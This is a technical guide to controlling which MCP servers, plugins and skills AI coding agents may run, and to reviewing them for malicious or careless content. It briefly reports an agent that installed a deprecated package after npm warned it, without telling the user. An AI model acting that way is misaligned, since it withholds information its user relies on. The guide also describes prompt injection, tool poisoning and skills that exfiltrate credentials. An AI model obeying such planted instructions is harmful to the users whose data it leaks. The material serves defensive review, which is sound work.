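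### Approving the e-mail server in three ways

The e-mail vendor's server is at `https://mcp.mailvendor.example/mcp`, and the company's instructions tell employees to call it "mail". Suppose the vendor also publishes a local version, which employees launch with `npx -y mailvendor-mcp`, a command that downloads the package from npm and runs it. In Claude Code, the administrator could approve the vendor's server by name, launch command or web address. The table shows what would run under each option if it were the only entry on the allowlist and employees called every server in the example "mail".

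| Only entry on the allowlist | Vendor's remote server | Vendor's local server | A stranger's remote server | A stranger's local server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name: `mail` | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Command: `npx -y mailvendor-mcp` | Blocked | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| Address: `https://mcp.mailvendor.example/*` | Runs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The name entry approves a label that the user chose. Anyone who can edit an employee's configuration can give another server the same label, and employees may do so innocently, because "mail" is an obvious name for any mail server. A denylist of names has the same weakness as OpenClaw's, because a new name gets past it. Anthropic states that a name entry in either list "is not a security control", and GitHub describes names as a convenience. But GitHub's comparison of its two methods lists names under "secure matching",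 so an administrator who reads only that comparison could choose the weakest option.

The command entry is much better, because Claude Code compares the whole command, with every argument in order. But it doesn't check the contents of the package that the command fetches. If an attacker took over the vendor's npm account and published a new version, the approved command would run it. GitHub's example allowlist includes `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, which approves whatever version is newest at the time. If a command runs a local file, such as `node server.js`, anyone who can replace the file can replace the server.

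Claude Code also ignores the environment variables in a server's configuration when it compares commands. Some variables change what Node.js loads at startup, which is why OpenClaw strips `NODE_OPTIONS`. An administrator who needs to control these values in Claude Code can define the server in `managed-mcp.json`.

Amp identifies the npm or Python package a command would run and looks for it in the company's registry, rather than comparing the whole command. Any version of an approved package passes, so a hostile update gets through here too. But Amp blocks several substitutions that an exact command match can miss. It refuses servers whose environment sets `NODE_OPTIONS`, `PATH` or variables that configure the package manager, and commands with options that add packages or fetch them from elsewhere. Amp also accepts a harmless change of version number, whereas Claude Code would block the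 command until the administrator updated the list.

The address entry suits the remote server best, because a stranger's server cannot easily take over the vendor's web address. But the administrator learns nothing from it about the software at that address, which the vendor can change at any time. It also doesn't identify the account, so an employee who signed in to the approved server with a personal account at the same vendor would pass the check, and company mail would go out through that account.

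Copilot converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them, which stops someone from disguising a blocked host with capital letters, Unicode characters or percent-encoding. Wildcards need more thought because an entry such as `https://*.mailvendor.example/*` covers every subdomain. If the vendor gives its customers their own subdomains, the company has approved those as well.

In Claude Code, a pattern with a full hostname and no port matches only the standard port. A deny entry for `https://staging.mailvendor.example/*` would therefore not block a server on port 8443 of the same machine. Matching only the standard port is safe in an allowlist, but a denylist entry should name every port.

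Allowlists that mix entry types can also surprise people. In both VS Code and Claude Code, once an allowlist contains an address entry, remote servers have to match an address, and once it contains a command entry, local servers have to match a command, but neither rule affects the other kind of server. If the administrator approved the mail server by address and a local tool called "calendar" by name, any local program named "calendar" could run. Replacing that name with a command would prevent this.

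### When the runtime cannot fetch the policy

Amp has the simplest rule. If a machine cannot reach the registry, Amp blocks every MCP server that machine would start. If a company hosts its registry on the office network, employees in the office can start approved local servers, but Amp blocks all remote servers, including the e-mail server, because its own service checks those and cannot reach the office network. An employee working from home without a connection to that network would lose the local servers too. Clearing the registry address in the settings, by contrast, permits every server.

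Copilot's registry policy can fail open. If a machine has never received a restriction and its first request fails, the registry policy does not restrict it. Since version 1.145, VS Code keeps the last restriction it received if a later update fails, but signing out or switching accounts clears the stored copy. VS Code recommends a device policy, `ChatMCP`, for companies that cannot accept this risk.

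Claude Code behaves in a similar way by default. According to Anthropic, it fetches the company's settings at startup and then every hour. If the startup request fails, it uses its cached copy. A machine without a cached copy runs without the server-delivered policy, though any policy stored on the machine still applies. Even when the first request succeeds, a session can briefly run without the server-delivered policy, because Claude Code opens the session while the request is still running. If a developer signs in at startup, however, it first waits up to five seconds for the policy.

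Both companies have a setting called `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` that requires a fresh policy at startup. If the request for the policy fails, Claude Code exits, Copilot's command-line client and app restrict the affected operations, and VS Code blocks Copilot features until the request succeeds. Without the setting, Copilot's command-line client and app rely on a one-hour cache and can fall back to an older copy after a failed download.

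The drawback is that an outage at the policy source stops people from working. This may matter less for Claude Code, since a developer who signs in to Anthropic's service would usually lose access to the model in the same outage. The disruption would be greater on a company network that blocks the settings address but allows another route to the model.

An old policy is mostly harmless unless the administrator has just changed it, for example to block a compromised server. Having no policy is more serious. Putting the policy on the laptop through MDM or a protected file prevents this without making every start depend on the network. Anthropic also considers this method stronger because the operating system can stop users from editing the file.

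Copilot blocks a malformed or unverifiable configuration, according to GitHub's August announcement. Claude Code instead drops the invalid parts of a policy, reports an error and applies the rest, with stricter fallback values for some keys. An administrator can test a policy change on one machine by running `claude doctor`, then trying to add a server that the policy should refuse.

### Approving a marketplace or one plugin in it

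A plugin marketplace is a registry, often a Git repository. In both Copilot and Claude Code, `strictKnownMarketplaces` limits which marketplaces people can use. Claude Code also has a denylist, `blockedMarketplaces`. In Copilot, setting `strictKnownMarketplaces` turns off the built-in marketplaces, and an empty list prevents installation from any marketplace.

When the setting was released as a preview in June, GitHub (2026) described it as removing the risk that users install untrusted plugins. It stops employees from installing plugins from a stranger's repository, but the company still has to trust anyone who can add plugins to the approved marketplace, now or later. If an administrator approves a marketplace for one good ticket plugin, employees can also install the other 50 plugins in it and any that its owner adds next month.

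Copilot's `enabledPlugins` key controls individual plugins. Each entry combines the plugin's name with its marketplace, as in `tickets@company-tools`, because two marketplaces can each have a plugin called "tickets". OpenClaw's list uses a bare id, so it cannot distinguish between the two. In Copilot, a value of `true` installs the plugin for everyone and requires it to stay on, while `false` blocks it.

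The key has no setting for "optional but permitted". According to VS Code's documentation, enterprise plugin settings can only require or block plugins. An administrator who wants people to choose among three reviewed plugins could block the rest of a public marketplace one by one, but new plugins would get through until someone blocked them. The practical solution is for the company to run its own marketplace containing only those three plugins and put only that marketplace on the strict list.

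The form of the marketplace entry also affects what the company has approved. A GitHub entry can name a whole repository or a single branch, tag or commit, and pinning a commit keeps the catalogue from changing. Administrators can also approve marketplaces by host. MPT Solutions' *Your Claude Plugin Marketplace Needs More Than a Git Repo* gives an example rule for Claude Code that matches a company's own GitHub server. Such a rule is convenient, but it approves every repository on that server, including any created later.

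Copilot administrators can use `autoUpdate` to force automatic updates on or off for each extra marketplace. If they don't set it, the client follows its own default or the user's choice. With updates on, the marketplace's owner decides when new code reaches employees.

Marketplace rules do not replace server rules, because one plugin can contain both a skill and the configuration for an MCP server. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) advises companies to use MCP allowlists alongside their plugin settings. If the ticket plugin tried to connect to an unapproved server, the MCP allowlist would block the connection, but it would not stop the plugin's written instructions from reaching the model or a skill's script from running.

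### What Agent Plugins 1.0 standardises

Developers used to package the same skill and server separately for each runtime. On 6 August 2026, Amazon Web Services, Anysphere (maker of the Cursor editor), GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common format, Agent Plugins 1.0, and Google joined as a maintainer the same day. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as the runtimes that supported it at launch, but not Claude Code. Apache Magpie, an open-source project that distributes skills, was still shipping two kinds of manifest in August because no single one worked everywhere.

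The Agent Plugins specification defines a plugin as a directory with a manifest, `plugin.json`, at the top. Version 1 has only two component types, skills in a `skills/` folder and MCP servers in an `mcp.json` file. The manifest's two required fields are the specification version and the plugin's name. Compatible runtimes must look in the same places, so a reviewer always knows where to find a plugin's portable parts.

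Under the specification, the runtime rejects the whole plugin if the name is missing or the version is unsupported, but only reports an unknown extra field in the manifest. If one server entry is invalid, the runtime skips it and loads the rest, so that one broken server does not disable a plugin's useful skills. Administrators therefore cannot assume that every component of a successfully installed plugin is running.

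A runtime must refuse any file in the package whose real location is outside the plugin's directory, including one reached through a symbolic link. This prevents a plugin from presenting, say, the user's SSH key as one of its own files. The specification states that these rules do not sandbox the programs a plugin starts, so the ticket plugin's server, once running, can still open that key.

The rules also do not keep a plugin's code inside its directory. A server entry can launch any program by its bare name, and one of the specification's examples launches a database server through `npx`. A reviewer who reads every file in such a plugin may not have read the code that runs, because `npx` can fetch it later.

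The plugin format does not include a verified identity, which is what an allowlist most needs. A plugin's name can contain up to 64 lower-case letters, digits, hyphens and full stops, and the specification does not require it to be unique. The author and repository fields are optional, and runtimes check only that they have the right data type. Two unrelated publishers could both release a valid plugin called "tickets" and name the same author. Omitting verified identity is reasonable for a packaging format, but approving a plugin by name alone would repeat the mistake of approving the e-mail server as "mail".

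According to the guide to Agent Plugins for runtime developers, the standard also does not prescribe matters such as marketplaces, updates, permission prompts, trust policy and sandboxing. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly assigns decisions about what people may install and run to publishers, provenance systems and each runtime's policy. The standard also lets a runtime either pass its existing environment variables to a plugin's server or remove them, so the same server could receive a developer's API keys under one runtime and not under another.

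Runtimes can add their own features in separate directories that other runtimes ignore. Copilot uses `com.github.copilot/` for hooks, custom agents and commands, so a plugin that provides only a skill in Cursor may also run hooks in Copilot. A company that reviewed the plugin only in Cursor before approving it for both would miss those hooks, so the reviewer has to read the directory for every runtime that employees use.

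Existing Copilot policies for plugins and marketplaces apply to Agent Plugins without any new setting, which saves administrators work. These policies apply only in Copilot, so the same plugin in another runtime is subject to that runtime's rules.

### What central control costs

Central control lets one administrator review the e-mail tool server once for 200 employees, most of whom would lack the time or knowledge to do it themselves. If somebody compromises a server, the administrator can block it everywhere, usually within about an hour. If the company collects Claude Code's usage data, the administrator can also see which servers employees use and check whether a new rule would interrupt anyone before introducing it.

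The burden of an allowlist falls mostly on employees, who have to wait for approval when they need a new tool. Specialists wait most often. *Feature Request*, a proposal about GitHub Copilot, asked for central control because a user could send data to an unvetted tool. It also argued that a single policy would be too restrictive, because security and testing teams often need tools that most developers should not have. GitHub's team overrides address much of this complaint, since a company can let a team use its own list in place of the default. Amp can apply its registry check only to named users, but the check then doesn't restrict anyone else.

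The software can cause other problems. If a new Claude Code policy blocks a server that an employee already uses, the server disappears from the list with no explanation, and the employee may spend an hour looking for a fault. VS Code turns off its Claude and Codex integrations by default when any Copilot managed settings apply, because those runtimes cannot enforce the settings. A company that only wanted to manage its plugins could therefore lose two popular tools. Since version 1.147, administrators can permit the integrations again, but Claude and Codex sessions then run without Copilot's controls on servers, plugins and permissions.

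People also find ways around rules that slow them down. If the company blocks the e-mail server, an employee might paste customer messages into a personal chatbot account, or ask an agent with shell access to call the vendor's web interface directly. An MCP allowlist prevents neither. Blocking the direct call requires limiting the agent's network access or commands, which Copilot's managed settings can also do. Pasting happens outside the runtime, and if the allowlist makes it the quickest way to work, the company may end up with less control over customer data than before.

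For a company of this size, a short default list with overrides for specialist teams is probably worthwhile, provided somebody answers requests within a day or two. Approving the e-mail server by address, locking the list and storing the policy on each laptop would take an afternoon, but answering requests is ongoing work. A company that can't spare anyone for this would be better off with a short denylist, strict network limits and an honest account of what employees can still connect to.

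## Reviewing a component before approving it

An administrator with 200 employees and the support team with its one Gateway both have to decide whether each requested component goes on the allowlist. How carefully they should review it depends partly on what share of components are bad. Published figures range from 0.16% to more than a third, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

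### How many components are bad

Koi Security, the company that exposed lotusbail, audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026 and found that 341 of them, or 11.9%, were malicious. According to The Hacker News, 335 of these looked professional but had documentation listing a "prerequisite" that the user had to install first. On a Mac, this led to Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and other data. The malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets and YouTube tools, and some used misspellings of ClawHub's own name. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

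Koi's rate therefore mostly reflects how many skills one campaign uploaded. It was a good reason to be wary of ClawHub that month, but it is weak evidence about the registry before or since.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined far more skills and confirmed far fewer attacks. In January they collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills from public GitHub repositories. Pattern matching, helped by a language model that read the written instructions, flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers then ran each flagged skill in a container with fake credentials and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. They saw something suspicious in 762 cases, and two of the researchers independently examined each one. They confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One publisher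 who imitated well-known brands accounted for 54.1% of the 157. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

They describe 157 as a lower bound, since each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When they rechecked 413 of the flagged but unconfirmed skills, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would add about 80 skills if the sample is typical. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the minute. It is unclear how many of those triggers are harmful, but if all were, the true rate would be about 4%.

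A scan of 3,984 skills from ClawHub by Snyk, a security company, confirmed 76 malicious payloads, but a figure of 1,467 also circulates. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scan "identified 1,467 malicious payloads", a claim that goes back to the headline of Snyk's blog post of 5 February 2026. The table in that post lists 76 confirmed malicious payloads, 534 skills (13.4%) with at least one critical issue, and 1,467 skills (36.82%) with any security issue. The technical report behind the post, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), also gives 76. An "issue" in that report can be that a skill reads web pages or has access to a payment system, and plenty of honest skills have to do one or the other. The headline also puts the rate of prompt injection at 36%,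 but the scanner detected it in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills.

The 76 confirmed malicious skills are 1.9% of the sample. This is a minimum, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to check every skill that their scanner flagged. They report that their critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed skills. However, they found those skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so this rate doesn't measure how many attacks the scanner missed.

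Less evidence is available for MCP servers. Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed 542,207 components from npm, PyPI (the main Python registry), MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports the findings as shares of the components Ox flagged, not of all those it examined. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (harmful instructions in a tool's description), and 16% ran code on installation or import. Among flagged skills, those shares were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. The article doesn't give the number of flagged components, so readers can't use these percentages to work out how likely a given server is to be bad. The percentages are more useful as a guide to which parts of a component to check.

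None of these counts includes OpenClaw's native plugins, so the support team can't use them to estimate how likely it is that "tickets" is malicious. A plugin written in good faith can still be dangerous, so the review has to look for careless mistakes as well as attacks.

### What a reviewer looks at

The reviewer should read the package that people install, since the project's web page may describe something else. For an npm package, `npm pack <package-name>` downloads the archive without installing it.

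A reviewer can start by checking who publishes the component and where its source is. OX Security could identify a source owner for 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers. A marketplace listing is poor evidence of quality, since OX Security also reports that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without any review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Download counts are not much better, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious skills with significant download counts.

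It also matters whether anyone still maintains the component. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a Glow Labs study of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. Some of the packages came from a repository that its maintainers archived in May 2025, where Glow Labs found four high-severity vulnerabilities that nobody will fix. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice from npm, and installed it without telling the user. So a person should choose the package, even if an agent installs it.

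The reviewer next checks whether the published package matches the public source. npm does not check this. The publisher uploads an archive, and the repository linked from the package's page may contain different code. The reviewer can build the package from the commit the publisher marked as the release and compare the result with the archive file by file. Build tools often introduce small differences, which makes the comparison tedious, but an extra file is easy to spot.

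An npm package can contain scripts that run during installation. According to OpenClaw's installation documentation of 25 October 2026, OpenClaw installs a plugin's dependencies with `--ignore-scripts`, even if the operator's npm settings differ. A local MCP server that the Gateway launches through `npx` does not go through that installer, so the reviewer has to check its scripts separately. `--ignore-scripts` also does not stop code that runs on import or later, such as the code in Lotusbail that ran only after someone logged in.

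When reviewing a skill, checking `SKILL.md`, the file of instructions that the model reads, matters more than checking the installation scripts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for unintentional flaws in all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March. They found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in `SKILL.md` as in the installer scripts. Claude Code and similar products don't run those installers automatically, but an agent that reads a command in `SKILL.md` may well run it.

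Li, Guo and colleagues also checked skills' dependencies for known vulnerabilities. Few skills declare any dependencies. Among those whose dependencies a scanner could resolve, 49.6% relied on a version with a known vulnerability. In 78.3% of these, the vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill, so a check on the day of approval would have found most of them. But text from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

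Flaws in a skill's own code were rarer but much more serious. By reading the flagged code, Li, Guo and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which input from the agent could run as a command or as code. They tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. A reviewer with two hours would use the time better reading the plugin's own few files than working through a long list of dependency alerts. The exception is a dependency on a fork, such as lotusbail.

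Declared permissions take a few minutes to check. The reviewer reads the manifest and asks whether each entry fits the component's purpose.

Outbound connections take longer to check. Liu and colleagues found that 115 of the 157 malicious skills they studied had at least one behaviour that a reader could not have inferred from the description. Of those hidden behaviours, 47.2% were connections to undocumented addresses. One skill for automating workflows collected credentials and sent them to an address disguised as an analytics service. A reviewer can search the code for addresses and then run the component on a test Gateway with throwaway credentials while recording where it connects. The recording can reveal connections that even a careful reading misses, because code can assemble an address from pieces.

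Last, the reviewer reads everything the model will read, including tool descriptions, skills and any documentation the agent is likely to open. Warning signs include requests for secrecy, false urgency, steps unrelated to the component's purpose, and instructions to install something else. Names and file sizes don't help identify unsafe components. Liu and colleagues found a remote-access backdoor in a skill called "math-calculator", and they found no correlation between the length of a `SKILL.md` and the number of vulnerabilities in the skill.

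### The review of "tickets"

Suppose the support team reviews version 1.4.2 of "tickets" before putting it on the Gateway, and finds the following.

| Item | What the reviewer finds | Result and reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher and source | A small software firm with a named maintainer, a public repository and a release last month | Pass: the team knows whom to contact, and somebody still fixes faults |
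| Match between source and package | Every file matches a fresh build except `report.js`, which is not in the repository | Fail: the package contains code that its public source does not |
| Install-time scripts | None in the plugin. One dependency has a script that compiles a faster parser | Pass: OpenClaw skips the script, and the plugin works without it |
| Dependencies | 14 packages, none of them forks. One has a known vulnerability in a function that reads spreadsheets | Pass: the plugin never calls that function |
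| Declared permissions | Two tools, `ticket_search` and `ticket_update`, and no middleware or tool policies | Pass: both tools fit the plugin's purpose |
| Outbound connections | The ticket system, and a server of the publisher's to which `report.js` sends crash reports that include the open ticket | Fail: customers' words leave the company, and no setting stops it |
| Written instructions | Plain tool descriptions, but a bundled skill tells the agent to fetch and run the newest version of a helper program if a search is slow | Fail: the agent would run code that nobody has reviewed |

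The team should refuse this version, although nothing in it looks malicious. Passing one item does not make up for failing another, so a trustworthy publisher does not excuse crash reports that contain customer data. The publisher could quickly fix all three failures by publishing the source of `report.js`, turning the reports off by default and removing the helper from the skill. Suppose it does so in version 1.4.3, and the team reviews the changes and approves that version.

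If the publisher had refused, the team could have maintained its own patched copy, but it would have had to merge every later fix by hand. Running "tickets" in its own container, with access only to the ticket system, would have stopped the crash reports but not the instruction about the helper program, because the agent reads that instruction in a skill.

### What ClawHub's audits check

ClawHub audits the skills and plugins that people publish there, but the team's copy of "tickets" comes from npm and gets no such audit at installation. By October, OpenClaw looked up ordinary package names on ClawHub by default, and the operator had to add the prefix `npm:` to get the npm package. If an unrelated publisher has put a package with the same name on ClawHub, a colleague who forgets the prefix will install that one instead.

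According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits* (25 November 2026), an audit covers the instructions or plugin metadata, the declared permissions and environment variables, the installation instructions and the included files. It mainly checks whether a release's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. A powerful component can therefore get a clean result if its power is disclosed and suits its purpose.

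ClawHub gives each release a risk level (low, medium or high), which describes how much power the release has in normal use, and one of six statuses. "Pass" means that ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk. "Review" means that the user should read the findings first, "Warn" means that there is a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means that nobody should install the release. "Pending" means that the audit hasn't finished, and "Error" means that it could not finish. The public summary omits low-confidence findings, so a release marked "Pass" can still have some.

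ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, does the overall analysis. It also considers results from the SkillSpector scanner and, for skills only, from A.I.G, a scanner made by Tencent's Zhuque Lab. A September copy of the same page also lists VirusTotal, but the November copy does not. VirusTotal was good at recognising known malware such as Atomic Stealer, but it missed every malicious skill in AgentTrap.

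The scanners can't inspect everything. A.I.G version 0.2.1 cannot inspect Python bytecode, the compiled form of a Python program, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains it until Tencent releases a fix. Rejecting what a scanner can't read is the right choice, and teams can do the same in their own reviews.

ClawHub's audit *Policy Layer (CBS) + Security Layers* (2026) gives a security plugin the status "Warn", with five findings. It describes the plugin as openly disclosed but able to take over command approval on the Gateway and fast-track risky commands similar to ones approved before. It recommends keeping human approval for destructive operations, which is sensible, specific advice that leaves the decision to the operator. According to the page, ClawScan does not execute the skill, so the audit can't report anything that appears only when the code runs.

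### Which results stop an installation

Before OpenClaw downloads a community plugin from ClawHub, it checks the release's trust record. The table combines this check with the operator's own install policy, as the documentation from October and November describes them.

| Result | What happens to the installation |
| --- | --- |
| A finding from A.I.G alone | Continues: the finding only feeds into ClawHub's analysis |
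| ClawHub status "Review" | Continues after OpenClaw prints the result and a link to the audit |
| ClawHub marks the release as suspicious | Continues only if the operator types the plugin's name to confirm |
| ClawHub has disabled the download or blocked the release | Stops |
| Install policy returns "allow" | Continues |
| Install policy returns "warn" | Continues only if someone explicitly accepts the warning |
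| Install policy returns "block" | Stops, and no flag overrides it |
| Install policy crashes, times out or returns something invalid | Stops |

Official plugins skip the ClawHub check when an operator installs them directly. The documentation does not specify what the installer does while an audit is pending or after one ends in an error, so an operator should look at the audit page before installing.

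The install policy setting, `security.installPolicy`, names a trusted command on the Gateway's machine. According to OpenClaw's configuration documentation, OpenClaw runs this command after placing the new files in a holding area and before continuing the installation or update. ClawHub reviews releases for all users, so this command is useful for rules specific to one machine. The support team could write a short script that blocks any plugin whose name and version aren't in the team's review records. A colleague who tried to install version 1.4.2 of "tickets" would then see a refusal and the reason for it.

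If the policy returns a warning, OpenClaw runs the check again after the operator accepts the warning. An operator can accept warnings in advance with `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning`, but this covers every warning in that command, so it shouldn't go into a script. Neither `--force` nor automatic installation accepts warnings.

According to its documentation, OpenClaw does not run the policy when the Gateway starts normally. The policy would therefore not have caught "mail-logger", which nobody installed, so the team still needs `plugins.allow`.

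### When the check itself fails

The rule that a crashed policy stops the installation is the opposite of how OpenClaw behaved in March. Versions up to 2026.3.28 scanned a plugin during installation but installed it even if the scan failed. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-41377, and GCVE's *GHSA-CWQ8-6F96-G3Q4* (2026) lists 2026.3.31 as the first fixed version. NVD's *CVE-2026-41377* classifies the weakness as "failing open".

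The maintainers rated the severity low. The operator still had to choose an untrusted package, and OpenClaw displayed the failure. Rapid7 likewise describes an attack that works only when an operator continues despite a visible warning. The rating seems fair for somebody at a terminal, but less so for an installation script whose output nobody reads. Whoever writes a malicious plugin also writes the files the scanner processes, and may be able to make the scan fail on purpose. A failed scan is no evidence that a plugin is safe, so the operator should treat the plugin as unreviewed.

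ai-neican (2026), a Chinese-language site, reported in June that OpenClaw had since removed its scanner for dangerous code and now relied on the install policy. This fits the October documentation, which lists the old option for overriding the scanner, `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`, as having no effect. If the report is right, operators who have not written an install policy get no local scan of a new plugin's code.

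According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026), some of OpenClaw's code for installing plugins could skip the policy check in versions from 2026.6.5 until the fix in 2026.6.9. A team can test its own version by trying to install a harmless plugin that the policy should block.

### What scanning misses

A component can pass every scan and download harmful content later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, depended on outside addresses that could change what the agent did. One was the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had the agent check every few hours for new versions of the skill's instructions and save them over the old ones. There is no sign that Moltbook's operator misused this, but whoever controlled the site could have sent new instructions to the agents of 1.5 million users. A reviewer would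 have found nothing harmful in the file, so the sign to look for is an address whose contents the agent will follow or execute.

Some malicious code also stays inactive until something triggers it. The triggers that Liu and colleagues could not set off within a minute might depend on a date, a particular user or a later session. A longer test catches more of these, but the team will use the plugin for longer than it can test it.

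A scanner that reads only code would skip most of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues labelled in their malicious skills. Of the 632 vulnerabilities, 84.2% were in the written instructions in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5% were in executable code. Tools that also read the instructions have to judge what they mean. A company may archive its mail by copying every outgoing message to a fixed address, but Liu and colleagues found an e-mail skill that used blind copies to send everything to an attacker.

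The same sentence in a skill can also have different effects in different conversations, because it enters the model's context along with everything else, so nobody can list in advance everything it might cause. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports an argument by Noma Security, another security company, that defenders can record each call to an MCP tool and compare it with known actions. This difference is a good reason to prefer a tool with a fixed set of functions to a skill when either would work.

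Reviewing a component also can't stop an attack that doesn't need a flaw in it. Li, Guo and colleagues ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent and planted instructions in the outside content that the agent read. The agent executed the planted command in 48.5% of cases, almost always in its own shell while it was building the command to start the skill. The planted text reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0% of cases. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend that runtimes stop passing skill arguments through a shell. Until runtimes do, leaving `exec` off the tool allowlist protects better than a more careful review would.

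Reviewers often have no code to inspect when a component is a remote server. In Ox's data, 67% of MCP servers ran on machines the publisher controlled, where an outsider can't verify which code is running. Ox proposes asking who controls the tool, whether the team can verify the code it runs, and whether the team would know if that code changed.

The support team knows who runs its e-mail server because it has a contract with the vendor, but it can't verify the server's code. It can detect some changes by saving the names and descriptions of the server's tools on the day of approval and comparing them later, but it couldn't detect a change in what the vendor does with the messages. Approving the server therefore means trusting the vendor with customers' mail. The team can base that decision on the vendor's reputation and contract, and limit the potential damage by giving the agent access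 to only one mailbox.

Comparing versions also has a limit. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw, so there was no clean version to compare with. The first review therefore matters more than later ones.

### The audited copy and the running copy

A review covers only the copy the reviewer read, and the agent may load a different one. Shen and colleagues call this the audit-runtime gap. They compared twelve existing defences and groups of defences, including marketplace vetting, scanners and tools that restrict a running agent. Six screened skills on submission, but only one, a scheme for signing MCP packages, also protected the stored copy, and none let users trace a skill's versions.

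If a registry stores only a link to a skill, the publisher can change the contents after the audit. Someone may also alter the installed copy, and the support team's own agent could do this with an ordinary command. Claude Code would not ask the user to approve the edited skill again.

A team can also end up running a different version from the one it reviewed without any attacker being involved. If an operator installs an npm plugin without naming a version, and the newest release needs a newer OpenClaw than the Gateway has, OpenClaw installs the newest compatible older release instead. The team could review version 1.4.3 of the "tickets" plugin and end up running 1.3.

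Shen and colleagues propose a system called SIGIL, which works as follows:

1. A developer submits a skill, and a registry records exactly what it contains.
2. Several auditors examine the skill independently, by whatever method they prefer, and vote. Each puts down a deposit, and loses part of it for a vote that goes against the consensus or that later proves wrong.
3. If they approve the skill, the registry stores its contents or a hash of them, the permissions it may use, the audit report and the version history, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.
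4. When an agent needs the skill, a loader computes the hash of the copy it is about to use and compares it with the record. It passes the text to the model only if the two match, and it enforces the approved permissions.

Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL on 1,079 real skills. It detected every case of local tampering. Its accuracy was 97.6% on skills with harmful instructions, whether open or disguised, and 95.1% on skills that changed after approval. It also prevented 90.2% of attacks that combine individually harmless skills to cause damage, which a review of one skill at a time would miss. Looking up a skill in the registry took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of database, and the check on the user's machine took less than half a millisecond.

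The hash comparison is more reliable than the other results because it doesn't depend on the auditors' judgement of the skill. The auditors' committee had a false-negative rate of 1.5%, and Shen and colleagues assume that auditors with most of the voting weight are honest. The design also needs AI providers to make the loader the only way to load a skill. If an agent can open files freely, it could still read an altered skill as an ordinary document and follow it.

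A company that reviews components for its own employees doesn't need voting or deposits. It could get most of the same protection from one trusted reviewer, a list of approved hashes and a program that checks each component's hash against the list before loading it. Shen and colleagues designed SIGIL for skills, but the hash check would work equally well for a plugin such as "tickets".

A hash covers only the files in the package. The Moltbook skill could keep the same hash while the instructions it fetched changed, and the e-mail vendor's server has no package to hash. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to publish self-contained skills and leave updates to the marketplace. This gives the team a reason to refuse any component that downloads its own code or instructions, even one from a trusted publisher.

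## Pinning a version and verifying the pin

The support team approved version 1.4.3 of "tickets" and wants to keep running exactly that code. It can record a pin, which is an exact version, commit or hash that later installations must match. A pin works only if nobody can change what it refers to and the installer checks the files it receives against the pin.

### What can change under each kind of reference

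On npm, the label `latest` normally points to a package's newest stable release, so it moves with each new one. A Git branch moves with every commit. A Git tag usually stays on one release, but someone can delete it and recreate it on another commit (Docker, 2025). Benjamin Kapner, writing for Red Hat in August 2026, advises plugin maintainers to turn on tag protection, which prevents this, but a maintainer who can turn it on can also turn it off.

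An exact version is more reliable. On npm's public registry, a publisher cannot reuse a version number, even after withdrawing the release. A company's private mirror may not have that rule, and the installer cannot tell from the version number alone that a mirror has supplied a different archive. An integrity hash lets the installer detect the change, because altering even one byte of the archive changes the hash. The installer can then refuse the archive wherever it came from.

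A Git commit hash offers similar protection for source code, because Git computes it from the commit's files and history. The pin should include all 40 characters, since another commit's hash may begin with the same few. GitHub's *cli plugin reference* requires the full length for pins in Copilot's plugin catalogues.

The table applies each reference to "tickets" and the 14 packages it depends on.

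| Reference | Who can change what it fetches | Effect on "tickets" | Effect on its dependencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `latest` | The publisher, with any new release | The next installation may fetch 1.5.0, which nobody on the team has read | npm chooses the newest versions that "tickets" accepts |
| Git branch, such as `main` | Anyone who can push to the branch | Each installation fetches the newest commit | Can change, unless the installer follows a lock file in the repository |
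| Git tag, such as `v1.4.3` | Anyone who can move the tag | Probably the same commit each time | Same as for a branch |
| Exact version, `1.4.3` | On npm, nobody outside npm itself; on a private mirror, whoever runs it | The same release | Can change between installations |
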